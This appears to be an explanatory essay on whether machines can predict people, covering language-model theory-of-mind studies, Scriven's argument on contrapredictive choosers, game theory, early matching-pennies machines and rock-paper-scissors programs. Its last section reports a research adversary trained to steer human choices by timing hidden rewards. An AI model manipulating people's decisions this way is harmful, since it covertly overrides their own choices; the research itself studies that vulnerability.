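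de Haan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by turning reasoning on and off in the same model, Anthropic's Claude. On their altered versions of classic tasks, Claude scored 10 out of 14 points with reasoning and 7 without. Reasoning didn't help at all with one kind of alteration. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is away. The flower is presumably in plain view when Adu comes back, so he should go to the suitcase. Claude worked through the events one by one, identified the story as a classic false-belief task and chose the chest. Because it had misread the situation, the additional steps only led it to the wrong answer more carefully.

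### Comparing several explanations

Extra computation seems to help more when a program uses it to test competing explanations. Kim and colleagues call their method thought-tracing:

1. A language model divides a story into events and works out which of them the character noticed.
2. It suggests four explanations of what the character is thinking, with equal weights.
3. After each event, it updates the explanations and estimates how likely the character's next action would be under each.
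4. The program gives more weight to explanations that made the action likely. When a few explanations have most of the weight, it may drop weak ones and copy strong ones.
5. The language model summarises the explanations, and uses the summary to answer questions about the story.

A woman who opens a kitchen cupboard might want a glass, want some food, be looking for her keys or be checking for a leak. If these explanations are equally likely, each has a probability of 25%. She then lifts the sofa cushions. If the probability of doing that is 0.9 for someone looking for keys and 0.1 under each of the other three explanations, the probability that she is looking for her keys rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 75%.

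Thought-tracing raised the score of GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, from 59.5% to 76.0% on the reworded Sally–Anne stories, while asking it to reason step by step raised the score to only 67.0%. Kim and colleagues say that models using thought-tracing outperform reasoning models, and GPT-4o beat o1 on this test. But on the test about searching a home, o1 scored 76.5% and GPT-4o's best version scored 69.0%.

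*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a problem very similar to the café example. A simulated person walks away from an open Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one. She can't see whether the Japanese restaurant is open until she gets closer. It is closed, so she goes back and eats Chinese food, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. The best explanation is that she likes Japanese food most, Chinese second and Mexican least.

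The researchers gave GPT-4o a list of 20 hypotheses about her tastes, each with a prior of 5%. Their method uses the language model to estimate how likely each move would be under each hypothesis, then combines the estimates with Bayes' rule. They compared it with simpler instructions and with ReAct and Reflexion, two methods that use repeated rounds of reasoning.

| Method | Probability given to the best explanation |
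|---|---|
| Language model with Bayes' rule | 48.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 11.9% |
| ReAct | 3.7% |
| Immediate answer | 1.2% |
| Reflexion | 0.3% |

Because the person ended up eating Chinese food, ReAct and Reflexion became more confident that she preferred it. They did not account for her first move towards the Japanese restaurant, and repeated reasoning did not correct this. In a further experiment, leaving the final calculation to ordinary arithmetic tended to help smaller language models most. On questions about what somebody searching a home was looking for, the method got 67.5% right with GPT-4, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people.

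Two other projects keep only explanations that pass a check. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross et al., 2025) describes a game-playing program that forms hypotheses about other players and favours those that correctly predict what the players do. It did better than earlier programs in various competitive and cooperative games, and testing and refining the hypotheses was important to its success in the complex ones. *DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues) reports that language models gave better answers with extra computing and a second program that scores each change in a character's beliefs. The second program was trained on simulated examples in which formal rules determine what each character should believe. No such rules determine what real people believe, so a system for predicting them would have to check its explanations against their behaviour, as the game-playing program does.

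### The best recent result

In *Mental World Modeling*, Fei and Zhao (2026) tested newer models than the other studies did, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. They used 448 stories told in text, pictures or video, and asked the models which of six actions a character would most likely take next. Their full procedure records the physical situation and everyone's mental states, works out what the character can perceive, and predicts the results of all six actions before choosing one.

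The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (how often a model is right when it gives a particular answer) and recall (how often it gives that answer when it is correct). The correct answers were spread almost evenly over the six positions, so the scores should be close to accuracy.

| Method | Average of eight models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the six actions but not the story | 31.3 | 33.2 |
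| Answers immediately | 63.3 | 69.6 |
| Reasons first | 74.6 | 79.2 |
| Reasons six times and takes the commonest answer | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| Records physical and mental states first | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Full procedure | 87.9 | 90.7 |

Reasoning once added 11.3 points on average, but reasoning five more times added only 3.3. How a model used its computing mattered more. GPT-4.1, the weakest model, scored 84.9 with the full procedure, slightly above the strongest model's score with six attempts.

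Fei and Zhao conclude that the advantage of their procedure doesn't come from using more computing. The comparison with six attempts doesn't establish this, because the full procedure may well use more computing than six attempts do. It makes two predictions for each of the six actions, one physical and one mental, and also has several other steps. Still, removing the mental states lowered the average score by 12.1 points, so at least some of the improvement depends on what the models compute. Removing the physical facts lowered the score even more, by 16.5 points, because you can't work out what someone believes without knowing what they could see.

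People scored 98.5 on the same task, 7.8 points above the 90.7 that the best model reached with the full procedure. So nearly all the stories had an answer people could agree on, and contained enough information to identify it. That makes them more like chess positions than like the bank's mortgage records. More computation could in principle close the whole gap between the model and people, but it could not raise the bank's predictions above 70%.

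The other experiments on longer reasoning also used stories or simulated characters, so none measured how much extra computation helps predict a real person. In research on lies, which comes closer to measuring this, Samaradiwakara and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning often made language models less accurate.

### Whether the prediction arrives in time

Any method that improves predictions through extra computation reduces the machine's speed advantage. A life insurer can let a program run all night, but a negotiator may have only a few seconds before the other side starts to wonder about the silence.

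The time needed depends on whether the program can make its estimates in parallel. In the restaurant problem, checking 20 hypotheses against four moves takes 80 separate estimates. If each takes two seconds, making them one at a time takes 160 seconds. If the computer handles all 20 hypotheses at once and updates them after every move, it has an answer two seconds after the last move.

A long chain of reasoning is harder to speed up because each step depends on the one before. At 50 tokens a second, a model needs about 41 seconds to write 2,048 tokens. Nobody would notice that delay in a negotiation by email, but in person the conversation could move on before the model finished.

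## Predicting an opponent who does not want to be predicted

Most of the people in these studies lost nothing when a researcher predicted them correctly, but a poker player, a general or a smuggler can lose a great deal when an opponent does. That gives them a reason to work out what the opponent expects and do something else. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether anyone could predict such a person even in principle, and they disagree partly about whether the predictor or the person being predicted can calculate faster.

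### Doing the opposite

*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, by the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), starts from self-defeating predictions. For example, an insurer refuses to cover a driver for collisions because of his terrible record. The driver realises that the insurer expects him to have another serious accident, so he takes more care and doesn't have one.

That driver only wanted to avoid an accident. Scriven was more interested in people he called contrapredictives, who want above all to do something other than what the predictor expects. Surprising the predictor is worth more to such a person than the difference between her best option and her worst. Suppose a smuggler can take a coast road or an inland road. The coast road is £300 cheaper, but she will lose £10,000 of cargo if the police are waiting on the road she takes. She will pay the extra £300 to avoid them.

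Scriven's argument, applied to the smuggler, goes like this:

1. The police have some information about her, including any theories they use to draw conclusions from it.
2. She knows what information they have, and can work out everything it implies about her choice before she has to set off.
3. Suppose it implies that she will take the coast road. The police reason correctly, so they predict the coast road.
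4. She repeats their reasoning, arrives at the same prediction and takes the inland road.
5. The prediction is therefore wrong. If the information had implied the inland road, she would have taken the coast road, and the prediction would have been wrong again.

Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or none. The police can't get around this by reasoning that she will do the opposite and sending their cars to the inland road, because she can repeat that reasoning too. However many times they change their minds, she avoids the road they finally choose.

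It was already well known that announcing a prediction can make it false. Scriven's case goes further because the police never announce their prediction. They could still predict what she would do if they had information she didn't know about and she acted on a mistaken idea of what they expected.

A third person might also succeed where the police fail. A journalist who knows that the police expect the coast road can predict the inland road, as long as the smuggler isn't trying to surprise the journalist as well. Scriven points out that the smuggler can defeat one fewer predictor than she has options. With two roads, if the police predict one and the journalist predicts the other, one of them must be right.

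Some critics objected that if the police really knew everything about her, she could not do the opposite of what they predicted. Scriven answered with an experiment anyone can try. Somebody guesses whether you will turn your head left or right and tells you the guess, and you turn the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching the one an all-knowing predictor would have made. After ten rounds, the chance that none matched is less than one in a thousand, so you have almost certainly defied at least one guess that an all-knowing predictor would also have made.

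### Out-thinking the predictor or tossing a coin

If the smuggler doesn't know what information the police have, she can choose at random. Scriven gives a formula for how much better she does if she can work out their prediction instead. Let u be the value of surprising the police and n the number of roads, and suppose the roads are otherwise equally good. If she chooses at random, the police guess her road with probability 1/n, so she surprises them with probability 1 − 1/n. If she knows their prediction, she surprises them every time. The gain from knowing it is therefore

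$$u - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)u = \frac{u}{n}$$

If a smuggler has £10,000 at stake, knowing which road the police predict he will take is worth £5,000 to him when there are two roads, but only £1,000 when there are ten. With many roads, he can do nearly as well without thinking about the police.

Scriven advises people who want to avoid prediction to give themselves more options. In his Cold War example, the United States can defend only one city properly, which gives it a 75% chance of stopping an attack on that city. If the Soviet Union chooses at random between two cities, the chance of stopping the attack is 0.5 × 75% = 37.5%. If it chooses among five, the chance falls to 0.2 × 75% = 15%. The extra cities may be less valuable targets, but in this example the attacker still gains overall.

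### Who can finish calculating

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found that Scriven's argument has a hidden assumption that the police and the smuggler can both finish their calculations. The police must have enough computing power to finish their prediction, because otherwise their failure shows only that they were too slow. The smuggler must have enough to finish repeating their calculation, because otherwise she won't know which road to avoid. But the police have to allow for her simulation of them, and she has to allow for theirs, so the amount of calculation each side needs depends on how much the other does.

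For any given smuggler, there could be a police computer powerful enough to predict her, and any police computer could face a smuggler with enough computing power to avoid it. It doesn't follow that both could have enough power at the same time, just as two numbers can't each be larger than the other even though every number has a larger one.

Suppose each side needs ten more steps than the other has to finish its calculation. If the predictor has P steps and the avoider has A, the predictor finishes only if P ≥ A + 10, and the avoider finishes only if A ≥ P + 10. They can't both finish, because P would then have to be at least P + 20.

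| Predictor's steps | Avoider's steps | Steps the predictor needs | Steps the avoider needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | 110 | 130 | The predictor finishes and is right |
| 100 | 120 | 130 | 110 | The avoider finishes and escapes |
| 105 | 100 | 110 | 115 | Neither finishes, so the predictor has to guess |

The side with more computing power wins if its lead is at least ten steps. With a smaller lead, the predictor may still be right, but only by luck. The figure of ten is invented, and real requirements could follow a different rule. Lewis and Richardson argue only that there is no reason to believe both sides could finish their calculations. They add that this assumption must be suspect because it leads to Scriven's conclusion, but that argument will persuade only readers who already doubted the conclusion.

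Lewis and Richardson also consider an avoider who can calculate for as long as she needs before choosing. No predictor with limited time to calculate could predict her choice. But if she can have unlimited time, so can the predictor, and then neither ever stops calculating. Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

According to *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009), I. J. Good, who published "Free will and speed of computation" in 1971, was also among those who thought the puzzle depended on how fast each side can calculate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that to predict Bob, Alice needs only "a bit more computational power" than he has. Aaronson compares this to a result in computer science that one program can simulate every program in a large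 class while taking only slightly more steps than they do.

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, proved that any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decisions themselves. Suppose a program could correctly predict any decision-maker's yes-or-no answer in no more time than the decision-maker takes. A decision-maker could then be built to run the program on itself and give the opposite answer. The program would be wrong about this decision-maker, so no such program can exist.

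A predictor may know a shortcut for a particular person. Lloyd used to go to a restaurant in Santa Fe with his wife, study the menu for a long time and feel that he might order anything. He always ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife always knew he would. Lloyd writes that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the person making it. His proof doesn't show this for every decision, and his lunch order is a counterexample.

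### What the race leaves out

The best argument that faster machines will outguess people is the race, in which both sides have the same information and the one that can calculate more wins. But the argument depends on several conditions that rarely hold outside philosophy.

The predictor must have perfect data and know all the laws that govern the other side's choice. Faster calculation can't make up for missing facts, as with the bank's mortgage customers. Aaronson therefore thinks the obstacle is that Alice may be physically unable to gather enough information about Bob, not that she may lack computing power.

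The avoider must also choose without a randomiser. If she tosses a fair coin, a predictor with 120 steps does no better than one with ten. Lewis and Richardson set this tactic aside because it makes a person only as unpredictable as the coin, which is enough for a smuggler but less than Scriven wanted to show.

To predict her, the police also need her to have no computer of her own. With one like theirs, she could reduce their lead until neither side could finish its calculations. Scriven thought a sensible person trying to avoid prediction would hire her own observers to study her, so that she could learn what her opponents had learned.

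Finally, the prediction must stay secret until it is too late for the opponent to respond. Aaronson suggests that Alice could seal her prediction of Bob's choice in an envelope and let him open it after he has chosen. But a prediction is often useful only if somebody acts on it beforehand, and the action may reveal it. If the police park on the coast road an hour before a smuggler leaves, she can send someone to check the road.

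Rummens and Cuypers argue that a real prediction has to come a definite time before the event. If the chooser learns of it and has time to do the opposite, she can prove it wrong however fast the predictor is. A predictor could always wait until she can no longer change her mind, but they say this would make the idea of prediction rather meaningless. That criticism goes too far for some contests, since a goalkeeper who reads a penalty taker's run-up a fraction of a second before the kick may stop the shot. But a general who needs two days to move his troops gets nothing from a prediction that arrives an hour before the attack.

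Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* gives an even simpler example of how little computing it takes to defeat a prediction. A box has a red light and a green light. Somebody enters a prediction of which light will come on, and the box turns on the other one. Suppose a predictor in the same universe knew all the laws of nature and everything about some past moment, and could do unlimited calculation. If the laws fix the future, it should always be right, yet every prediction it entered into the box would be wrong.

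These can't both happen, so philosophers have tried to explain what would stop the predictor. It might be unable to know the complete state of the universe, compute what the laws of nature imply, or know those laws. Dorst favours the last explanation. On his view, the laws are a summary of everything that ever happens, including what the box does after the prediction, so the predictor can't have had the correct summary when it made its prediction. Whether or not he is right, once the box receives the prediction, a simple switch is enough to defeat a predictor with unlimited computing power.

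### What a correct prediction is worth

Real predictors are right some of the time, and the game of matching pennies shows what this is worth. Two players each put down a coin at the same moment. The predictor wins £1 if the coins show the same side, and the other player wins £1 if they don't. A predictor that is right with probability q earns an average per round of

$$q \times 1 + (1 - q) \times (-1) = 2q - 1$$

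A predictor earns nothing on average at 50% accuracy, 20p a round at 60%, and £1 a round at 100%. Aaronson once wrote a crude program that correctly guessed which of two keys people would press next about 70% of the time, which would earn 40p a round in this game.

The table shows what a predictor can earn from three ways of playing.

| How she plays | Best guess | Accuracy | Her average loss per round |
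|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 60% of the time, with no other pattern | Heads | 60% | 20p |
| Heads half the time, but changes sides after 60% of rounds | The opposite of her last coin | 60% | 20p |
| Tosses a fair coin | Anything | 50% | 0 |

A player who keeps switching between heads and tails still plays heads half the time, so a predictor that only counts heads would miss her pattern. It also has to look at the order of her choices. A person with a pencil could find either an uneven count or a regular order.

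The predictor mainly needs enough earlier rounds to learn from, and if the opponent plays only once, it has none. Someone who plays heads 60% of the time will typically play it about six times in ten rounds, but a fair coin gives six or more heads about 38% of the time. Even in 100 rounds, a fair coin gives between 40 and 60 heads about 95% of the time, so 60 heads would be only weak evidence of a pattern.

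Against a player who tosses a fair coin, no method of prediction helps. If the computer guesses heads with probability h, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}h + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - h) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever h is. She can even tell the computer what she is doing. This is equilibrium play, and it protects her against a machine of any speed.

People are bad at making up random sequences, so she should use a real coin, or some other source of chance such as the second hand of a watch. She also needs the right probabilities, which aren't always 50–50. Suppose the predictor wins £2 for matching heads, while all the other stakes stay at £1. If she plays heads with probability p, the predictor's average winnings are:

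$$\text{guessing heads: } 2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1$$

$$\text{guessing tails: } (1 - p) - p = 1 - 2p$$

If she plays heads 40% of the time, the predictor earns an average of 20 pence a round whatever it guesses. If she tossed a fair coin instead, it could guess heads every time and earn an average of 50 pence. She still loses money with the best mixture because the rules are now against her, but no amount of prediction can make her lose more than 20 pence a round on average.

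Following a coin flip is harder when one option is much worse. A general might understand why he should sometimes march through a swamp, but still refuse when the coin lands that way. If his opponent knows he will refuse, the opponent can rule out the swamp, which makes the general easier to predict.

### The risk of exploiting a pattern

A machine that uses a prediction also becomes predictable. Suppose it detects that its opponent plays heads 60% of the time. Its most profitable strategy is to guess heads every round, which earns an average of 20p a round. But if she notices, she can play tails every time and win £1 a round. The machine then loses in one round what it earned, on average, in five.

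The machine could guess heads only slightly more often than tails. This reduces the risk, but it reduces the profit by the same proportion.

| How often the machine guesses heads | Average profit if she plays heads 60% of the time | Average loss if she switches to tails every time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4p | 20p |
| 75% | 10p | 50p |
| 100% | 20p | £1 |

In each case, the machine risks five times its expected gain. It might still win money overall if it detected her change quickly, but she may have planned the change from the start. She could play heads 60% of the time for 100 rounds at £1, lose about £20, then play tails when the stake rises to £50.

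In *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), the computer scientists Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm studied when a player can safely exploit an opponent. They define a strategy as safe if, on average, it earns at least as much as equilibrium play guarantees, whatever the opponent does. Equilibrium play is always safe. Earlier researchers had claimed that no other strategy was, but Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that a player can sometimes depart from equilibrium safely if the opponent makes certain mistakes.

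A "gift" is a mistake that loses money even against an equilibrium player who isn't trying to exploit it. Matching pennies has no gifts, because the equilibrium player chooses as a fair coin would, and every way of playing breaks even against that. A machine therefore has to take some risk to exploit an opponent's bias towards heads in that game.

Suppose we add a third option, standing the coin on its edge, which loses her £1 whatever the machine guesses. If she does this once, the machine is £1 ahead of what equilibrium play guarantees, and it can risk that £1 by guessing heads in the next round. If she has set a trap and plays tails, the machine loses the £1 and is back to what equilibrium play guarantees.

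The machine can safely gamble only what it has won through its opponent's mistakes. Suppose it wins £1 on a fair coin toss and then gambles it. In other games it will lose £1 on the toss, with no lucky win to cover the loss. If it gambles whenever it has been lucky, a clever opponent can make it lose money on average. The machine therefore has to calculate how much of its winnings came from the opponent's bad play, which is easier in a card game with known rules than in a war or a business deal.

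Scriven saw a similar problem with secret information. If the police act on a secret source every week, the smuggler will notice that her guesses about them keep failing, and she will start choosing at random. He concluded that a predictor with good secret information should save it for a very large gain, because using it once makes later successes less likely.

### When foresight makes a player worse off

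Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. Perfect foresight is ideal in such a game because it is like seeing the other player's coin before putting down your own. In other games, seeing the other player's move first can be a disadvantage.

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. The table gives a human driver's payoff first and a machine's second, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

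| | Machine swerves | Machine goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **She swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **She goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the machine can predict her perfectly and always chooses its best reply, and she knows this. If she swerves, it will go straight, because 4 is better than 3, and she will get 2. If she goes straight, it will swerve, because 2 is better than 1, and she will get 4. So she goes straight, and the machine has to swerve. The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience in his 1983 book *Superior Beings*, where he used game theory to study how a being with godlike powers would fare against a human.

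The machine does worse because she knows it can predict her. If she thought it was an ordinary driver, she might swerve out of fear, and the machine would predict this, go straight and get 4. A company that advertises how well its negotiating software predicts people may therefore lose some of its advantage.

She doesn't need to believe that the machine is perfect. Suppose it predicts her correctly with probability q and always acts on its prediction. If the payoffs are amounts and not just rankings, her averages are:

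$$\text{going straight: } 4q + 1(1 - q) = 1 + 3q$$

$$\text{swerving: } 2q + 3(1 - q) = 3 - q$$

If a crash gives her 1 point, going straight is better whenever q is above 0.5. But real crashes are much worse. If a crash loses her 20 points instead, going straight is worth 4q − 20(1 − q) = 24q − 20, which is better than swerving only if q is above 0.92. The worse the crash, the more accurate the machine's predictions must be for going straight to be the better choice.

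The machine can protect itself by giving up the ability to respond. If it locks its steering wheel straight and she sees this in time, she has to swerve. The machine then wins because she can predict it, and its ability to predict her no longer matters.

### When people want to be predicted

The economist Thomas Schelling described games in which both players win if each can predict the other. For *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people to name heads or tails without talking to their partner. Both partners would win a prize if they named the same side. Thirty-six people chose heads and six chose tails. Two people picked at random from this group would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two people who each tossed a coin.

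These players had the same two options as in matching pennies, but a bias towards heads now helped them. Schelling also asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place or time. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. A machine that knew about these habits could meet a stranger more reliably, which the stranger would want too.

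In such a game, announcing a prediction can make it come true. Rummens and Cuypers describe someone who always does what a revealed prediction says, the opposite of Scriven's contrapredictive. If you tell her she will be at the station at noon, she goes there. Any other place in New York would have worked as well, so the prediction takes no skill. It comes true because she hears it and wants to go along with it.

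Being predictable can also benefit someone when the predictor decides how to treat them before they act. Aaronson discusses the best-known example, a thought experiment called Newcomb's problem. You can open the first of two boxes or both. The second box contains $1,000. The first contains $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected you to open only that box, and is empty if it expected you to open both. By the time you choose, the money is already there or it isn't, so opening both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than opening only the first. Yet when the predictor is right, people who open only the first box leave with $1 million, and those who open both leave with $1,000.

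Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. Aaronson would open one box, but he says the hard part is explaining how that could make sense when nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes. It is much less controversial that you would want the predictor, before it decides, to expect you to open only one.

Customers of a bank that lends only to people it expects to repay are in a similar position. An honest borrower benefits if the bank accurately predicts whether she will repay, because it will then offer her a loan. But she might want to hide how urgently she needs the money, since the bank could use that to charge her more interest.

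## Games in which machines have tried to predict human players

Matching pennies was one of the first games in which a machine learned people's habits and used them to win. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes two machines that David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built at Bell Laboratories in the 1950s to play the game against their colleagues. Hagelbarger's 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, gives as a reason for the work that a computer that adjusts to change might be useful to telephone companies, which serve huge numbers of people whose needs keep changing.

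### Two machines made of relays

Hagelbarger's machine, SEER, had too little memory to store a whole game, so it kept only three facts about recent rounds: whether it had won the round before last, whether it had then repeated its choice or switched, and whether it had won the last round. These facts combine into eight possible situations. For each one, a counter running from −3 to +3 recorded whether repeating or switching would have won. Because the counter could not go beyond 3 in either direction, old rounds soon stopped affecting it.

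SEER also stored whether it had won the last two times it was in each situation. It followed the counter if it had won both, followed it three times in four if it had won one, and chose at random if it had lost both. So if a player started to outguess it in one situation, it soon chose at random there.

Hagelbarger reported that SEER won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against people, or about 53%. Random guessing would almost always win between 4,800 and 5,000 of them, so the result wasn't luck. But the advantage was small, worth about 6.5p a round at stakes of £1.

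Shannon's machine used about half as many relays and tracked the player's behaviour instead of its own. For each of eight similar situations, it stored whether the player had repeated or switched her choice the last two times. If she had done the same thing both times, it predicted that she would do it again. Otherwise it guessed. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes Shannon's remark that the machine was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's method than to John von Neumann's. Von Neumann had analysed the game mathematically, while a character in Poe's story "The Purloined Letter" wins by reading his opponents.

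Shannon's and Hagelbarger's machines then played each other several thousand times, and Shannon's, the smaller of the two, won by about 55 to 45. Hagelbarger attributed the win to its agility. When Breazu and colleagues simulated ten matches of 200 rounds between the two machines, Shannon's won all ten, by an average of 113 to 87. Their own program, which searches the whole game for earlier examples of the latest pattern, beat both machines by about the same margin.

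A player who knew how Shannon's machine worked could easily beat it on paper. Suppose she switched the last two times a particular situation came up. The machine now predicts a switch, so she repeats and is certain to win. Her last two actions in that situation now differ, so the next time it comes up the machine guesses at random, and she has an even chance of winning. If she repeats in that round too, the machine will predict a repeat the time after, and she can switch and be certain to win. Her certain wins alternate with even chances, so she wins 75% of rounds on average. This is hard to do in actual play because she has to keep track of eight situations in her head.

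### How badly people randomise

These machines could win only because people didn't choose at random. *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021) reviews evidence that when people make up a series of coin tosses, they tend to include equal numbers of heads and tails, too few runs such as three heads in a row, and too much switching back and forth.

People can learn to be less predictable. In a 1986 study by Allen Neuringer, participants repeatedly got feedback on their made-up sequences and eventually produced ones that were indistinguishable from a computer's random sequences on the measures they had been shown, though a program might still find patterns on other measures. Competition also helps, as people playing matching pennies produce more random sequences than people who are just asked to make one up. The directions of professional tennis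 players' serves and footballers' penalties also seem highly random, perhaps because opponents have exploited their habits for years.

Players have little reason to drop a habit that their opponent doesn't exploit. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* found that people chose rock too often against a computer that played all three moves equally often, but this did not hurt their chances of winning. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* reports a much stronger habit in macaques, which ended up choosing the same move over 90% of the time against computers programmed for equilibrium play.

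The preference for rock is also too weak to help an opponent much. In a contest at Zhejiang University in China, players chose rock 106.6 times on average in 300 rounds, paper 96.3 times and scissors 97.1 times. An opponent who always played paper against an average player would win about 107 rounds and lose 97, a lead of only ten. To do much better, a program has to use the order of the choices.

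### Rock-paper-scissors against learning programs

The program in that contest, described in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), did use the order of moves. Its main version had five simple predictors, with memories of one to five rounds. The one with a two-round memory, for example, checked what the player had usually chosen after paper followed by scissors. Before each round, the program compared how well the predictors had done over the last five rounds and used the best one.

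Each of 52 students played 300 rounds for money, knowing that the opponent was an AI. The program beat more than 95% of them. On average, it won about 37 more rounds than the student when it used five predictors, and 36 more when it used ten. If a third of the rounds were draws, a lead of 37 means about 118 wins and 82 losses. If both players chose at random, the lead would be 28 or less about 95% of the time. The student who did worst won 47 rounds and lost 198.

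The most successful memory length varied greatly between students, so the students had different habits. The program had no information about them before the match, and its calculations are trivial for a modern computer. It won by keeping an exact record of choices that the students had probably forgotten.

Brockbank and Vul tested which habits people can drop when an opponent exploits them. They analysed games from 192 students, who each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of eight programs. Each program tracked one kind of pattern and played whatever would beat the student's most likely next move. The simplest programs stored three counts. One of these programs counted how often a student moved "up" to the choice that beats their last one (from rock to paper, say), moved "down" to the choice it beats, or stayed. The most complex programs stored 27 counts, such as how often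 a student made each choice after each combination of their previous two.

Students often noticed what the simplest programs were doing and took advantage of it. If a program predicts that a player will move from rock to paper, it will play scissors, so she can win by playing rock again. Students reliably lost to the most complex programs. The more strongly people had shown a habit in earlier games against one another, the larger the lead of the program that exploited it tended to be, with a correlation of 0.96 across the eight programs. People kept many of the same habits even when an opponent was exploiting those habits.

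People can recover from simpler changes in an opponent's play. *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features* describes a competitive game in which opponents, including robots and a laptop, played straightforwardly until the fourth game, when they became deceptive. Nearly everyone lost the decisive round of that game, but in later games people won that round more than half the time. Brockbank and Vul's *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* reports strong evidence that pairs of people playing 300 rounds also exploited patterns in each other's moves.

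### Language models at the same game

Researchers have also compared language models with people by having both play against the same simple programs. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) tested a system that uses a language model to form hypotheses about its opponent. With GPT-4o, the system won about as often as people against most opponents, but it struggled against one that copied the player's previous move, which people find easy to beat.

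Newer models do better than people. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 411 people who had each played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 programs. Seven of the programs mostly followed a fixed rule, and eight learned from the player. Four language models then played 20 matches of 300 rounds against each program.

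Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 won more often than people. Against the programs with fixed rules, they did so mainly because they found the pattern sooner, and people who had enough rounds to learn eventually reached a similar win rate. Against the two hardest learning programs, people won less often than the one in three expected from random play, while these three models won slightly more often than that. The fourth model, OpenAI's smaller GPT OSS 120B, won less often against the fixed-rule programs as the match went on.

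To find out why, the researchers used an AI system called AlphaEvolve to write short programs that predict a player's next move. The simplest successful program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The one for the Gemini models counted what the opponent played after each of its previous moves, and the one for GPT 5.1 used an even larger table. The researchers treat these programs only as hypotheses about how the players choose.

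The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the models could presumably reread the whole match, while people saw only the result of the latest round and had to remember the rest. A person with a notebook might have found the patterns sooner. The models also played only against programs, never against people. The programs followed patterns that a good enough player could fully exploit, and people are less consistent.

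Theory-of-mind tests predict success in these games poorly. Nguyen, Flagg and Gonzalez (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making*, had 433 Americans play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program with a fixed rule, a program that sometimes departed from its rule, or another person. They also took tests of skills such as reading emotions from eyes and keeping track of what one person believes about another's beliefs. Most individual tests didn't predict how well people played. People who did better on the test of nested beliefs scored higher against the fixed-rule program, but that test did not clearly predict scores against other people. With only 20 rounds, luck may have hidden weaker relationships.

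### Steering people's choices

A machine that can predict how people react to rewards may also be able to control what they choose. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such a system in four steps:

1. People do a task under ordinary conditions.
2. A neural network learns to imitate them by predicting each choice from their earlier choices and rewards. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had already used this kind of network to study people with and without depression.
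3. A second program, the adversary, practises on the imitation and learns how to steer it.
4. The adversary then tries the same thing on new people.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares. If the chosen square carried a reward, they saw a smiling face and earned one cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would carry a reward. It tried to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task.

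The adversary hid the other square's rewards by assigning them once a player was regularly choosing the target, so she never saw them. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the adversary assigns the target's 25 rewards when she has an 80% chance of choosing it, and the other square's 25 rewards when she has a 10% chance of choosing that one. On average, she will find 20 of the target's rewards and only 2.5 of the other square's, so the target will seem clearly better to her.

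The researchers also gave the adversary two other tasks:

| Task | What the adversary controlled | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two squares (157 people) | When each square paid | People chose the target 70% of the time | 50% if people had no preference |
| Press a key for a common shape but not for a rare one (139 people) | When the rare shape appeared | 11.7 errors in 350 trials | 9.5 errors with random timing |
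| Invest money with a partner (209 people) | How much the partner repaid | The adversary earned significantly more | A partner that repaid at random |

In the second task, the adversary received no information about what each person was doing. It placed more of the rare shapes late in the session, when people were more likely to make mistakes.

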